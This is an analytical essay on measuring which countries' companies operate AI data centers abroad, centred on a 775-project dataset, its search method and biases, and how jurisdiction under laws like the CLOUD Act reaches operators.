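# Estimating who operates the world's AI data centers, with investment value as the measure of compute

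## Data centers, compute and whose law reaches them

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, and a data center's operator is often based in another country. The US companies Microsoft and Amazon operate data centers in many countries, and Chinese companies operate some in Africa and South Asia. To estimate how much of the world's computing capacity each country's companies operate, researchers collect public announcements of data center projects and record where each operator has its headquarters. They weight each project by its reported investment because few companies publish how many chips they install. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this kind, applied this method to 775 projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value.

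The main reason to count operators is legal. A government has some authority over its own country's companies wherever they work, so a count of operators roughly shows which governments might have a say over which data centers.

### What an AI data center is and how to state its size

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. This hardware is either graphics processors (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, or custom chips, such as Google's TPUs. The 775 projects are a broader group than this definition covers, because they include ordinary data centers and clouds, and sources describe only some of them as built for AI.

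There are three common ways to measure the size of such a site. The most direct is compute capacity, the number of calculations its AI chips can do per second. Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum by multiplying the number of chips by the peak rate on the chip's data sheet for 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs use.

The raw numbers are unwieldy, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit performance. One H100 counts as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that, but reaching the higher figure requires a shortcut for data with many zeros, which most workloads cannot use.

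The third measure is IT power, the electrical power available to the servers, network equipment and storage, in megawatts. It excludes cooling and other overheads, which make the facility's total power 20–50% higher. Power is often the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, because cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers the likely chip type and estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

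At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimated that the site, with two buildings operating in March 2026, had 206 MW of IT power (288 MW in total) and could perform 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the rate for one H100, gives about 254,700 H100 equivalents (H100e). The latest figures are 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e. Both are exactly four times the earlier ones, presumably because Epoch AI multiplies a per-building estimate by the number of buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a world total of roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025.

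Data centers do not always rank the same by power as by compute. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known site, at 1,037 MW, but its compute is only 818,000 H100e, or roughly 790 per megawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 MW) but more compute (1.11 million H100e), or roughly 1,175 per megawatt. Estimates of compute based on power can therefore be off by about half, even though power is directly tied to the chips, and investment value is a less direct measure than power.

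### Territory and nationality

Location is the obvious basis for authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct within its territory or with substantial effects there. Richardson and colleagues take this principle from the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard reference work. Much digital sovereignty policy rests on the same idea. India's Data Center Policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan both present domestic data centers as a way to protect national or European interests.

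International law also recognizes a nationality principle, under which a state may assert jurisdiction over its nationals, including corporations, even for what they do abroad. Governments invoke it less often for data centers, but it makes the operator a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its reach.

When Microsoft runs a data center in France, the territorial principle lets French and EU authorities regulate what happens there, including how Microsoft handles personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the nationality principle, the United States can claim jurisdiction over Microsoft, including what it does with the machines in France. If an American authority orders the company to hand over a French customer's files and EU law forbids the transfer, Microsoft cannot obey both, though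 each demand has a recognized basis. A customer from a third country would bring in a third government.

If OVH, a French cloud company, replaced Microsoft as the operator, the United States would lose its claim through the operator, even if the building, chips and customers stayed the same. It might still have separate leverage through export controls if the chips were an American design. A map of data center locations would look identical in both cases, which is why the researchers record operators as well as addresses.

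According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026), Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 left no doubt that US-headquartered providers cannot guarantee that data will stay out of reach of US legal process, wherever they store it and whatever their contracts promise.

### Operators as regulatory intermediaries

Disclosure of files is an old concern that applies to any cloud. People who work on AI policy are interested in operators because governments could use them to regulate AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments regulate developers partly through the companies that supply their computing, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers. Few companies can supply compute at the scale that the most advanced models need, and each typically serves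 several AI developers, so a regulator would deal with only a few firms.

Heim and colleagues would give operators four jobs: securing the site against theft of models, keeping records of who uses how much compute, verifying customers' identities and some of what customers say about their work, and in some cases enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off access. Operators already collect much of the necessary data because they meter usage for billing. Heim and colleagues think an operator could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and could estimate how much compute the job used. It could not tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Special hardware might eventually let customers prove such facts without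 revealing anything else, though nobody had fully validated it for this use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

An obvious way to evade the scheme is to split a training run across several operators, so that each piece stays below the size that triggers a report. Heim and colleagues respond that if the threshold sits just above today's largest models, and each new generation needs about ten times the compute of the last, a developer would have to use more than ten large operators, and there are hardly that many. This holds only as long as progress keeps requiring such jumps in compute. It also doesn't address a harder problem, which I think is the main one. Some operators are AI developers themselves or have close financial ties to one, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

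The United States took a first step in this direction with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required American operators to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, no explicit authority required an operator to stop a foreign customer's training run because the model might be misused later, and Heim and colleagues concluded that enforcing such a requirement would need new legislation. Using operators to regulate AI therefore remains a proposal. It appeals to a government with many companies abroad because it would apply to chips already installed in other countries, which are too late to control through export rules.

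### Laws that already reach data abroad

The law is further along for data than for compute. Congress passed the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in 2018 after investigators had trouble getting data that American companies stored abroad. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, explains that the act lets US law enforcement compel any provider under US jurisdiction to produce data, wherever it is stored. Daskal, a former White House security official, also objects to the common description of the act as a new surveillance power, because it did not change the legal standard investigators must meet or the process they must follow.

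The act's second part works in the other direction. It lets the US government sign an executive agreement with another country, whose authorities may then serve orders for data about serious crimes directly on American providers. They no longer have to send each request through US courts under a mutual legal assistance treaty, though they still can, as CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* points out. In eight years the United States has brought two such agreements into force, with the United Kingdom in 2022 and Australia in 2024, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Talks with Canada and the EU have stalled. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) attributes the freeze in the EU talks to a series of political events in 2026.

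The CLOUD Act was still in force, and still in dispute, at the end of November 2026. On November 23, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend it to foreign governments by December 19, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Rubio objected that France's SecNumCloud certification and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act shut out American providers. The EU act, which the European Commission proposed on June 3, would sort cloud services for government work into four tiers, with requirements that, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), American companies cannot meet while the CLOUD Act binds them. Host countries have thus started to write rules about the nationality of operators too.

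China's claim on its companies is worded more broadly. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and corporations to assist the country's intelligence work when directed, and Richardson and colleagues list both China and the United States among the countries that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. In his November cable, Rubio contrasted the two systems, saying that Chinese companies must hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. In an earlier cable, described in CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), the United States accused China of using infrastructure projects abroad to widen its access to data for surveillance, but gave little detail. The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing attaches great importance to data security. Both cables come from a rival government whose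 companies sell cloud services, so they are better evidence of American policy than of Chinese practice.

### A legal claim is not control

The US and Chinese governments do not necessarily control the machines their companies run abroad. Richardson and colleagues write that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' home country may all claim jurisdiction over the same site. They add that whether any of these countries can obtain data or restrict the use of chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

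Companies have some room to resist. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have both promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read these promises as an admission that the legal exposure remains. That seems right, because the companies would have little reason to offer compensation for something that could not happen. Microsoft also lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, which leaves the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. A court order for that data would yield little, so a government would keep its legal claim to the data but mostly lose control over it.

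On June 12, 2026, however, the US government moved to bar foreign nationals from the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI developer, and the company suspended access to them worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. A European lawmaker called the episode proof of a "kill switch". The State Department told its diplomats to answer that no "magic button" exists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The order concerned a developer's models, so it is weak evidence of whether an operator would shut down a data center in France against the French government's wishes. But it shows how quickly a home government can affect users abroad when the company complies.

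CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that the United States controls 75% of global AI compute and China 15%. "Control" could refer to where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them or whose orders the operator would follow, and these can involve different countries for the same chips.

The estimates measure only the operator's nationality. They exclude each country's own territory, where its government has a claim whoever runs the site. For any country, the relevant figure is therefore the share of all compute outside its borders that its own companies operate. Which sites count toward the total depends on the country. The 775 projects exclude American sites, as the calculation for the United States requires. The calculation for China would have to include those sites, so this dataset cannot give China's share.

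## Building a list of projects from public reports

No complete list of the world's data centers exists. According to Data Center Map's *About our Data*, which describes an industry database begun in 2007, no regulation requires operators to enter their sites in a central register. Every database therefore depends on what companies submit and what researchers find.

Richardson and colleagues compiled their list of 775 projects from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They searched in the second and third quarters of 2024, and they described the same method when they posted the paper on July 30, 2025 and when they presented it at the IASEAI conference in 2026. The list therefore stops before much of the current building boom. Kuehn and Chawla, in *Behind the Billions*, put worldwide capital spending on data centers, including those in the United States, at $455 billion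 for 2024 alone, compared with a total of $360 billion over all years for the 775 projects.

### The search, step by step

For each of 193 countries, a researcher first asked Perplexity, a tool that answers questions and links to web pages, whether the country had "any sovereign compute projects". The question listed data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds, and partnerships with large companies as examples. "Sovereign" here loosely means under the country's own control.

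Richardson and colleagues preferred Perplexity to an ordinary search engine because a single question can find projects that the press describes in different terms, which would otherwise take several keyword searches. Perplexity can also return "no", whereas a search engine returns loosely related pages. When Perplexity gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases such as Data Center Dynamics by hand, using a fixed set of terms.

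For each project, the researchers recorded 26 variables and the web addresses of the sources, taking no data directly from Perplexity's summaries. A Python script then extracted further information on the same variables from those sources, and the researchers reviewed this information by hand before adding it. They converted every sum to US dollars without adjusting for inflation. They moved unrelated material, such as national digital strategies and workforce training, to a separate part of the dataset. This left 775 projects in 123 countries.

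The manual review should catch most projects that an AI tool has invented or garbled. The bigger worry is projects that the search missed, which the review cannot recover. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, which gives recent projects slightly too much weight. This probably matters little, because the dataset is most complete for 2020 to 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large AI systems, avoided the problem by restating all costs in 2025 dollars.

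### What counts as a project

Richardson and colleagues include existing and planned projects, supercomputers and clouds, and exclude only sites in the United States. They state no minimum size, so a small government facility and a billion-dollar campus can each take up one row. Other lists are stricter. Data Center Map requires at least ten cabinets of equipment. Pilz and colleagues require a system, when it starts up, to have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer, and they leave planned systems out of their analysis.

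A row can also cover several sites, because Richardson and colleagues treat an initiative as one project even if it creates more than one facility. Companies describe their sites inconsistently. Data Center Map notes that one company may market a four-building campus as one data center, while another may market a similar campus as four. It therefore lists the campus and its buildings separately and links them.

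In the 775-project dataset, US operators account for 18% of projects and 48% of investment. The choice of what to count as one project affects the first figure much more than the second, because a $4 billion campus adds the same total investment whether it is listed in one row or four. This is a good reason to weight by investment even if money were a poor measure of compute.

Weighting does not correct for duplicates. If a government announces a project and the company announces it again a year later under another name, the money could count twice. Pilz and colleagues excluded 92 possible duplicates from a list of 825 entries. Richardson and colleagues do not describe a similar check.

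### From a news report to a row

Google's project in Visakhapatnam, India, shows how an announcement would become a row in the dataset. Google announced the project in 2025, after data collection ended, so it is not included. Kuehn and Chawla describe it as a $15 billion investment in an AI hub that combines gigawatt-scale data center capacity with new energy supply and undersea cables, which is enough information to fill in the main variables.

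| Variable | Entry for the Visakhapatnam project |
|---|---|
| Country | India |
| Year announced | 2025 |
| Project type | Data center |
| AI application reported | Yes ("AI hub") |
| Investment | $15 billion |
| Number of GPUs | Blank |
| US company involved | Yes (Google) |
| Operator | Google by default, after a manual check of its role |
| Setbacks | None reported |

A researcher would need other sources for the remaining variables, including the ownership model (public, private or a partnership) and the intended use. Quotations about the project's motives or difficulties would go into a separate qualitative part of the dataset, which holds more than 1,000 of them.

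The GPU entry is blank, as it is for most projects, so the full $15 billion would have to serve as the measure of compute, even though part of it pays for energy and cables. Adding this one row would raise the total from $360 billion to $375 billion and the US operators' share from 48% to 50%. Missing or including a single large announcement can therefore change the main result by two percentage points.

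### The word "sovereign"

The question to Perplexity may have turned up too many state-backed schemes and too few commercial sites. Governments often call a national supercomputer or state cloud "sovereign", while companies have less reason to use the word for ordinary commercial data centers.

The word did not fully restrict the search. CNAS's index *The Rise of Sovereign AI* applies the label more strictly and tracks 185 projects, 59% of them (about 109) infrastructure. The 775 projects clearly go well beyond that category, even allowing for the sites among them that have nothing to do with AI.

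But the mix of owners suggests a tilt toward projects with government involvement. Richardson and colleagues found similar numbers of private projects, public projects and public-private partnerships, so governments have a stake in roughly two thirds of them. Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80% of AI supercomputer performance in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts projects and the second adds up performance, including in the United States. Even so, two thirds looks high for an industry made up largely of commercial operators.

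The tilt's effect on the American share is less clear. Some people use "sovereign" to mean that the provider is domestic. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, an article about a study of cloud providers, quotes the researchers on European "compute sovereignty policies that aim to support European providers". In that sense, a Microsoft data center in Germany would not be sovereign compute, and Perplexity might leave it out, which would make the American share too low.

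However, the question also covered partnerships with large companies, which would bring in deals between governments and firms such as Microsoft or Amazon. The sites most likely to be missing are commercial data centers run by medium-sized local companies, which are neither state projects nor partnerships with large companies. Leaving them out would make the American share too high. Repeating the search for a few countries without the word "sovereign" would show which effect is larger.

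### How much one question can find

Each Perplexity answer draws on a limited number of pages. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, Perplexity returned an average of 8.6 to 10.2 sources per answer, depending on the language. Ten sources might be enough to cover the data center projects in Namibia, but they cannot cover those in India or Germany.

The manual searches did not necessarily fix this, because they were for countries where Perplexity found nothing clear. Richardson and colleagues describe no extra search for countries where it found many projects. The 123 countries with at least one project average only 6.3 each. The list is therefore probably least complete for large markets, which have the most projects to find.

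The search may also have missed data centers in small markets. The researchers found no projects in 70 of the 193 countries. They valued Perplexity's ability to answer "no", but they do not say whether a "no" counted as a clear result or led to a manual search. If it counted as clear, nobody checked those countries a second time.

Kuehn and Chawla put the world total at about 12,000 data centers, with 4,500 to 5,000 in the United States, which leaves 7,000 to 7,500 elsewhere. The 775 projects in the dataset equal about a tenth of the number outside the United States, but this is only a rough measure of coverage, because some rows cover several data centers and others cover sites that do not exist yet. The dataset probably captures a larger share of investment than of data centers, because expensive projects get more press.

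A more intensive search might still have fallen far short of a full count. Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for consecutive 12-day windows over six years and added searches by country and year. They went through more than 20,000 websites and found about 2,500 possible systems. They also drew on existing lists, including a few entries from Richardson's project. They still estimate that they cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, mainly because companies do not publish what they own.

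### Search engines and languages

A search tool can also return a skewed selection of what has been published. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Web search in Latin America* by asking three search engines and four language models, including Perplexity, about 1,901 news events in nine countries. They varied the language and the user's apparent location, and calculated an "effective number" of news outlets for each system. A value of 35 means that the sources overlap from one answer to the next as much as if the system drew evenly on 35 outlets.

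For questions in English from the United States, the closest match to the data center search, the effective number of outlets per country was about 35 for Perplexity and about 80 for Google. Perplexity's share of domestic outlets was only 1.8 percentage points above the average search engine's. Using Perplexity therefore probably narrowed the range of sources without making them more foreign. This evidence is indirect because the questions were about news events from spring 2025, and Richardson and colleagues may have used a different Perplexity model a year earlier.

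The language of the question probably matters more. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English questions about consumer products into five other languages and compared the websites that each system cited. They measured overlap as the number of sites cited in both languages divided by the number cited in either. Perplexity's overlap with English was mostly around 0.1 or less, and reached only about 0.22 for laptops in German. When they reworded the questions in English instead, the overlap for AI systems was often between 0.3 and 0.7.

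Richardson and colleagues give their question in English and mention no translations. Asking it in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese would probably have led to mostly different websites. Some of these would have reported the same projects, so the list of projects would have changed less than the list of sites. The rewording result is only partly reassuring about the word "sovereign", which changes what the question is about. The rewordings changed the form of the request, for example by asking for a ranked list.

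Translation would not have removed the bias entirely. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that AI systems relied heavily on English sources even for questions about non-English news. For Russian questions, the English Wikipedia and The Guardian together supplied 5.4% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for the most cited Russian-language outlet. English coverage may also give different figures from the original local reports. A wrong investment figure can substantially distort the estimates, because each project is weighted by its reported investment.

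This bias probably raises the estimated American share. US cloud companies announce their foreign projects in English, and the international press covers them. A Brazilian or Indonesian company that builds for its home market may appear only in the local press.

### The AI label and agreement between coders

Richardson and colleagues marked a project as AI-related if their sources reported an AI application, though they acknowledge that the wording is not standardized across sources. Companies have had a reason to mention AI in announcements since it became a selling point, while a cloud project from 2020 might have AI chips that nobody mentioned. The AI figures, such as the 56% of value that US companies operate, therefore describe projects that someone presented as AI projects. Pilz and colleagues instead required chips suited to AI training, which is more reliable but only works where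 information about the chips is available.

Many other entries called for judgment. Researchers had to decide whether two announcements referred to the same project, which of several sums to record, and whether a company ran a site or only supplied equipment. To keep these decisions consistent, each week a team lead gave the researchers feedback and the group met to discuss questions.

Richardson and colleagues do not report any measure of agreement between coders or an error rate for the Python script. Researchers usually test agreement by having two people code the same sample of projects independently, then publish how often they agree. Weekly meetings may well have reduced disagreements, but readers cannot tell how many remained. Such checks can be small. Kerche and colleagues tested their automatic classification of websites on 250 cases and reported 89% agreement with an existing classification.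 Because Richardson and colleagues released their dataset, other researchers could still recode a sample of it.

### The gap in Chinese data

The largest known gap in the dataset is China. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects, which account for 5% of investment value, or about $18 billion. Their projects outside China make up 6% of all projects and 1% of the value, or about $4 billion. This leaves roughly 15 projects and $14 billion for Chinese operators inside China, where Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are based. These figures exclude any projects in China with no identified operator. The amounts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

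Known chip purchases alone show that the $14 billion recorded inside China is far too low. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies spent $5 billion in 2023 on just two Nvidia models, the A800 and H800. That is more than a third of the recorded total, which covers all years and includes buildings. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that in 2024 ByteDance had about 310,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H100, and Tencent had about 230,000. Yet Chinese operators' share of the AI-labeled investment in the 775-project dataset rounds to zero.

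Later spending plans are much larger. According to Kuehn and Chawla, Alibaba has announced $53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, about three times the dataset's total for all Chinese operators. ByteDance reportedly plans capital spending of $23 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure, and the Chinese government is reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on data centers over five years. American companies were also spending far more by the time of these plans, so the plans show the scale of Chinese investment today but can't be used to measure what the search missed in 2024.

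Secrecy explains part of the gap. Richardson and colleagues write that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, and that this particularly affects projects in China. Pilz and colleagues describe the likely reasons. Announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and in 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers. US export controls on AI chips, introduced the same year, gave them another reason not to disclose their systems, especially if they used smuggled chips. Announcements that do appear often omit the type and number of chips, or give one total for several sites.

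The search method probably explains another part. Pilz and colleagues had two Chinese-language analysts look for systems in China and Hong Kong. They found 10–20% of China's total capacity as estimated by the market research firm IDC, about the same coverage as they estimate for the United States. This suggests that Chinese projects are not much harder to find than others for people who search in Chinese, so an English question to Perplexity was a poor way to look for them. Pilz and colleagues withheld details of their Chinese search to protect their sources, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had later lost content or started to serve malware.

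The gap matters for the main estimate because China has a large share of the compute outside the United States. In Pilz and colleagues' data, systems in the United States provide about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and systems in China provide 15%. (CSET gives the same percentages for what the two countries "control", but here they refer to location.) China would then account for 15 of the 25 percentage points outside the United States, or 60%.

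Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries. China is not one of them, so they apparently recorded no American operators there. If that is correct, US companies could operate at most 40% of AI supercomputer performance outside the United States, compared with 48% of all investment and 56% of AI investment in the dataset. The 40% limit is rough because it comes from a sample of AI supercomputers from early 2025. Richardson and colleagues also warn that missing Chinese data could make their estimate of American reach too high.

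The dataset is more reliable outside the United States and China. Without the roughly 4% of value that Chinese companies operate inside China, the American share rises to about 50%, and that figure does not depend on how much of their investment there the search missed.

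## Deciding who operates a project and from which country

Once a project is on the list, the researchers have to decide which company operates it. This is often unclear from press reports, because several companies share the work at a large site and any of them may announce the project.

DayOne, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Asia and Europe, is a typical case. According to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese report on DayOne's filing for a US share offering, the company builds sites and supplies space, power and cooling, while its customers install and run their own servers. Customers commit for 10 to 15 years and pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. The second-largest customer is Oracle, an American company that rents out computing power. A server in a DayOne building can therefore belong to Oracle and be used by a third company.

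### What each company can stop or see

| Role | What it can stop | What it can see and report |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner or builder | Little after handover, except by ending a lease | Who took over the site |
| Building operator | Everything in a hall, by cutting power, cooling or access | The tenant's name and power use |
| Chip owner | Its own machines, if it also runs them | The number and type of chips |
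| Cloud provider | One customer's account or job | The customer's identity, the chips rented and the hours used |
| User | Its own jobs | Everything about its work, including code and data |
| Financier | Nothing directly | Whatever its contract entitles it to know |

One company can hold several of these roles. When Google builds a site, runs it, owns the chips and uses them itself, it is the operator under any definition.

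A building operator has no precise way to stop one tenant's AI training. Cutting the power also stops everything else the tenant runs in the hall. DayOne generally charges tenants for the electricity they use, so it knows how much power they draw. It might guess from this that a tenant is running AI chips at full load, but it could not tell what the chips were computing, or for whom if the tenant is a cloud provider.

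A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how much computing each one buys, and it can close a single account. It is therefore much better suited than a landlord to the record-keeping, checking and enforcement that Heim and colleagues would assign to operators.

Financiers are less directly involved with the machines, but they can change who the operator is. 郑 (2026), in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, reports that if DayOne has not gone public by the end of 2030, a qualifying majority of its investors can require it to start a formal exit process. That process could lead to a sale to a buyer from another country, though it would not give any investor access to a server.

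### The rule for the 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either runs the data center or provides cloud services. They began with a list of well-known companies and labeled them as operators by default wherever they appeared. They then checked each case by hand and removed the label if the company had only supplied money or hardware, but still recorded that it was involved. They based each company's nationality on where it is headquartered.

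| Headquarters | Companies presumed to be operators |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon Web Services, Dell, Equinix, Gennext Technologies, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Raxio Group/Roha Group, VMware |
| China | 21Vianet, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo, Sugon, ZTE |
| Other countries | Orange, OVH, Paratus, Telefónica |

The "either/or" in the rule puts landlords and cloud providers in one category. Equinix is mainly a landlord. In Southeast Asia, for example, it offers wholesale capacity and network connections, according to the investment research site Sacra. An Equinix building in Johor full of Malaysian companies' servers would count as American-operated. The US government would have jurisdiction over Equinix, which can cut the power, but not over the Malaysian companies that can see the workloads. Counting only cloud providers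 would remove Equinix's portion from the American share.

Two companies at one site can also both meet the rule. In 2025 Oracle planned to become the only tenant on DayOne plots in Indonesia with room for at least 120 MW, according to The Star's *Oracle said to advance Indonesia cloud services plan* (2025). The article puts the typical cost of a data center that size at $1.2 billion or more. DayOne would run the building and Oracle would provide the cloud, so the money could count as Singaporean or American. Richardson and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases, but their published shares add up to 100%, so they apparently gave each project one nationality. Of the two companies, only Oracle is on the default list, so this project would probably count as American.

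Dell mainly sells servers, and VMware mainly sells software that other companies use to run their clouds, so they are odd choices for a list of presumed operators. The hand check has to catch every project where they were only suppliers, but an article that says Dell "will deliver" a national supercomputer, for instance, leaves Dell's role after delivery unclear. The Chinese companies Huawei, Lenovo, ZTE, Inspur and Sugon pose the same problem because they also sell equipment for other companies' data centers. Richardson and colleagues do not report how often the check removed a label, so the number of suppliers still labeled as operators is unknown.

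The companies missing from the list may matter more. Richardson and colleagues name Tencent as one of the two leading Chinese cloud providers, but it is not on the list. Neither are Brazil's Scala and Kenya's Africa Data Centers, although both are among the companies that appear most often in the dataset. A researcher had to establish these companies' role from the sources, whereas listed companies such as Microsoft were presumed to be operators unless the check showed otherwise. Where sources were vague, this would make listed companies more likely to be labeled as operators, and 22 of the 26 entries are American or Chinese. Some projects run by local companies may be among those with no identified operator, which account for 36% of the value.

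Raxio develops data centers in Africa. The list pairs it with its parent, Roha Group, and labels its projects American because Roha is based in the United States. Raxio's sites are small next to those of the big cloud companies, so this label probably adds more to the American share of projects than to the American share of value.

### Operating a site or having some role in it

Richardson and colleagues also counted how often American and Chinese companies had any role in a project, whether as operator, owner, financial sponsor, or hardware supplier or assembler. This wider definition makes a large difference for American companies.

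| Share of | US operator | US company in any role | Chinese operator | Chinese company in any role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 18% | 27% | 8% | 12% |
| All investment value | 48% | 68% | 5% | 5% |
| AI projects | 27% | 41% | 6% | 6% |
| AI investment value | 56% | 93% | 0% | 0.3% |

Richardson and colleagues recorded American companies as the operators of projects worth 48% of the $360 billion total. Counting every project in which an American company took part raises the share to 68%, a difference of about $72 billion. The same change adds many more projects for Chinese companies but hardly any value, which suggests that the projects where they are only suppliers or sponsors are small or have no published cost.

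Suppliers account for part of the 37-percentage-point gap for AI projects. Every AI project for which the researchers found chip information used American-designed GPUs, so even a site with a fully local operator may have an American company in a supporting role. The US government influences such a site mainly through export controls on chips, and the 93% is closer to a measure of that influence than of what operators could do.

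Another part of the gap comes from missing information. Domestic companies operate 19% of AI investment value, another 25% has no identified operator, and the shares of Chinese and other foreign operators round to zero. If American companies have a non-operating role in 37% of the value, at most 19 points of that can be in domestically operated projects, so at least 18 must be in projects with no identified operator. For nearly three quarters of the value with no identified operator, the researchers knew an American company was involved but not who would run the project. That company might be the future operator, or it might only have sold the servers.

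The any-role figures are also incomplete. If every AI project with known chips used American designs, most of the others probably did too, yet the researchers recorded an American company in only 41% of AI projects. The figures depend on which companies the press mentioned, and expensive projects get fuller lists of partners than cheap ones.

Companies hold nearly all of these roles. The US government directly sponsored 0.8% of the projects and Chinese government bodies just over 1%, even though 537 of the 775 projects involved a foreign company or government.

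### Counting by chip owner

The main alternative is to assign a site to whoever owns its chips. Epoch AI does this in its database of large AI data centers, where the "owner" is the chip owner and not necessarily the owner or operator of the building. It labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Site names do not consistently refer to the same role. In Epoch AI's overview, OpenAI Stargate Abilene is named after its user, although Oracle owns the chips, while the DayOne sites in Malaysia are named after the building operator.

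Epoch AI does not apply strict legal or financial criteria when it assigns chips to owners in its worldwide estimates. It wants to describe which companies control AI compute, and it warns against using the figures to value a company's assets. It may therefore assign all of the chips to a technology company that shares ownership with a developer or outside investors through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold one asset). This applies to some of xAI's data centers and will apply to Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI likewise assigns chips that serve as loan collateral to the borrower, and chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company to the cloud company.

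The last choice affects a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of about 1.74 million H100e used by OpenAI and 1.19 million by Anthropic at the end of 2025. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use, so nearly all of this compute is attributed to providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These providers are also American, so the choice doesn't change which country the compute is attributed to.

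When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the data center's operator and its user can be from different countries. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, and provided nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025. ByteDance also plans to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out such rented chips. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to cut off a user, because Nscale can close the account, but it is a serious omission for someone who wants to know how much compute Chinese developers have.

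### Three sites under three rules

The table shows how the choice of rule changes the nationality of three large sites.

| Site | Host country | Operator | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | China | Chinese (VNET) | Chinese (ByteDance, speculative) | Chinese (ByteDance, speculative) |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Malaysia | Singaporean (DayOne), possibly also American (Oracle) | Unknown | Probably mostly Chinese (ByteDance) |
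| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | American (OpenAI and Oracle), on weak evidence | Emirati (G42, likely) | American (OpenAI) |

The campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is Chinese under every rule. The site is run by VNET, which is on the default list under its former name, 21Vianet. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips. The site had 221 MW of IT power and about 123,000 H100e in October 2026. Even if the guess about ByteDance is wrong, the nationality is probably right, because Epoch AI estimates that the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which it assumes Huawei sells mostly in mainland China. The guess does affect which company could stop or report on a workload there.

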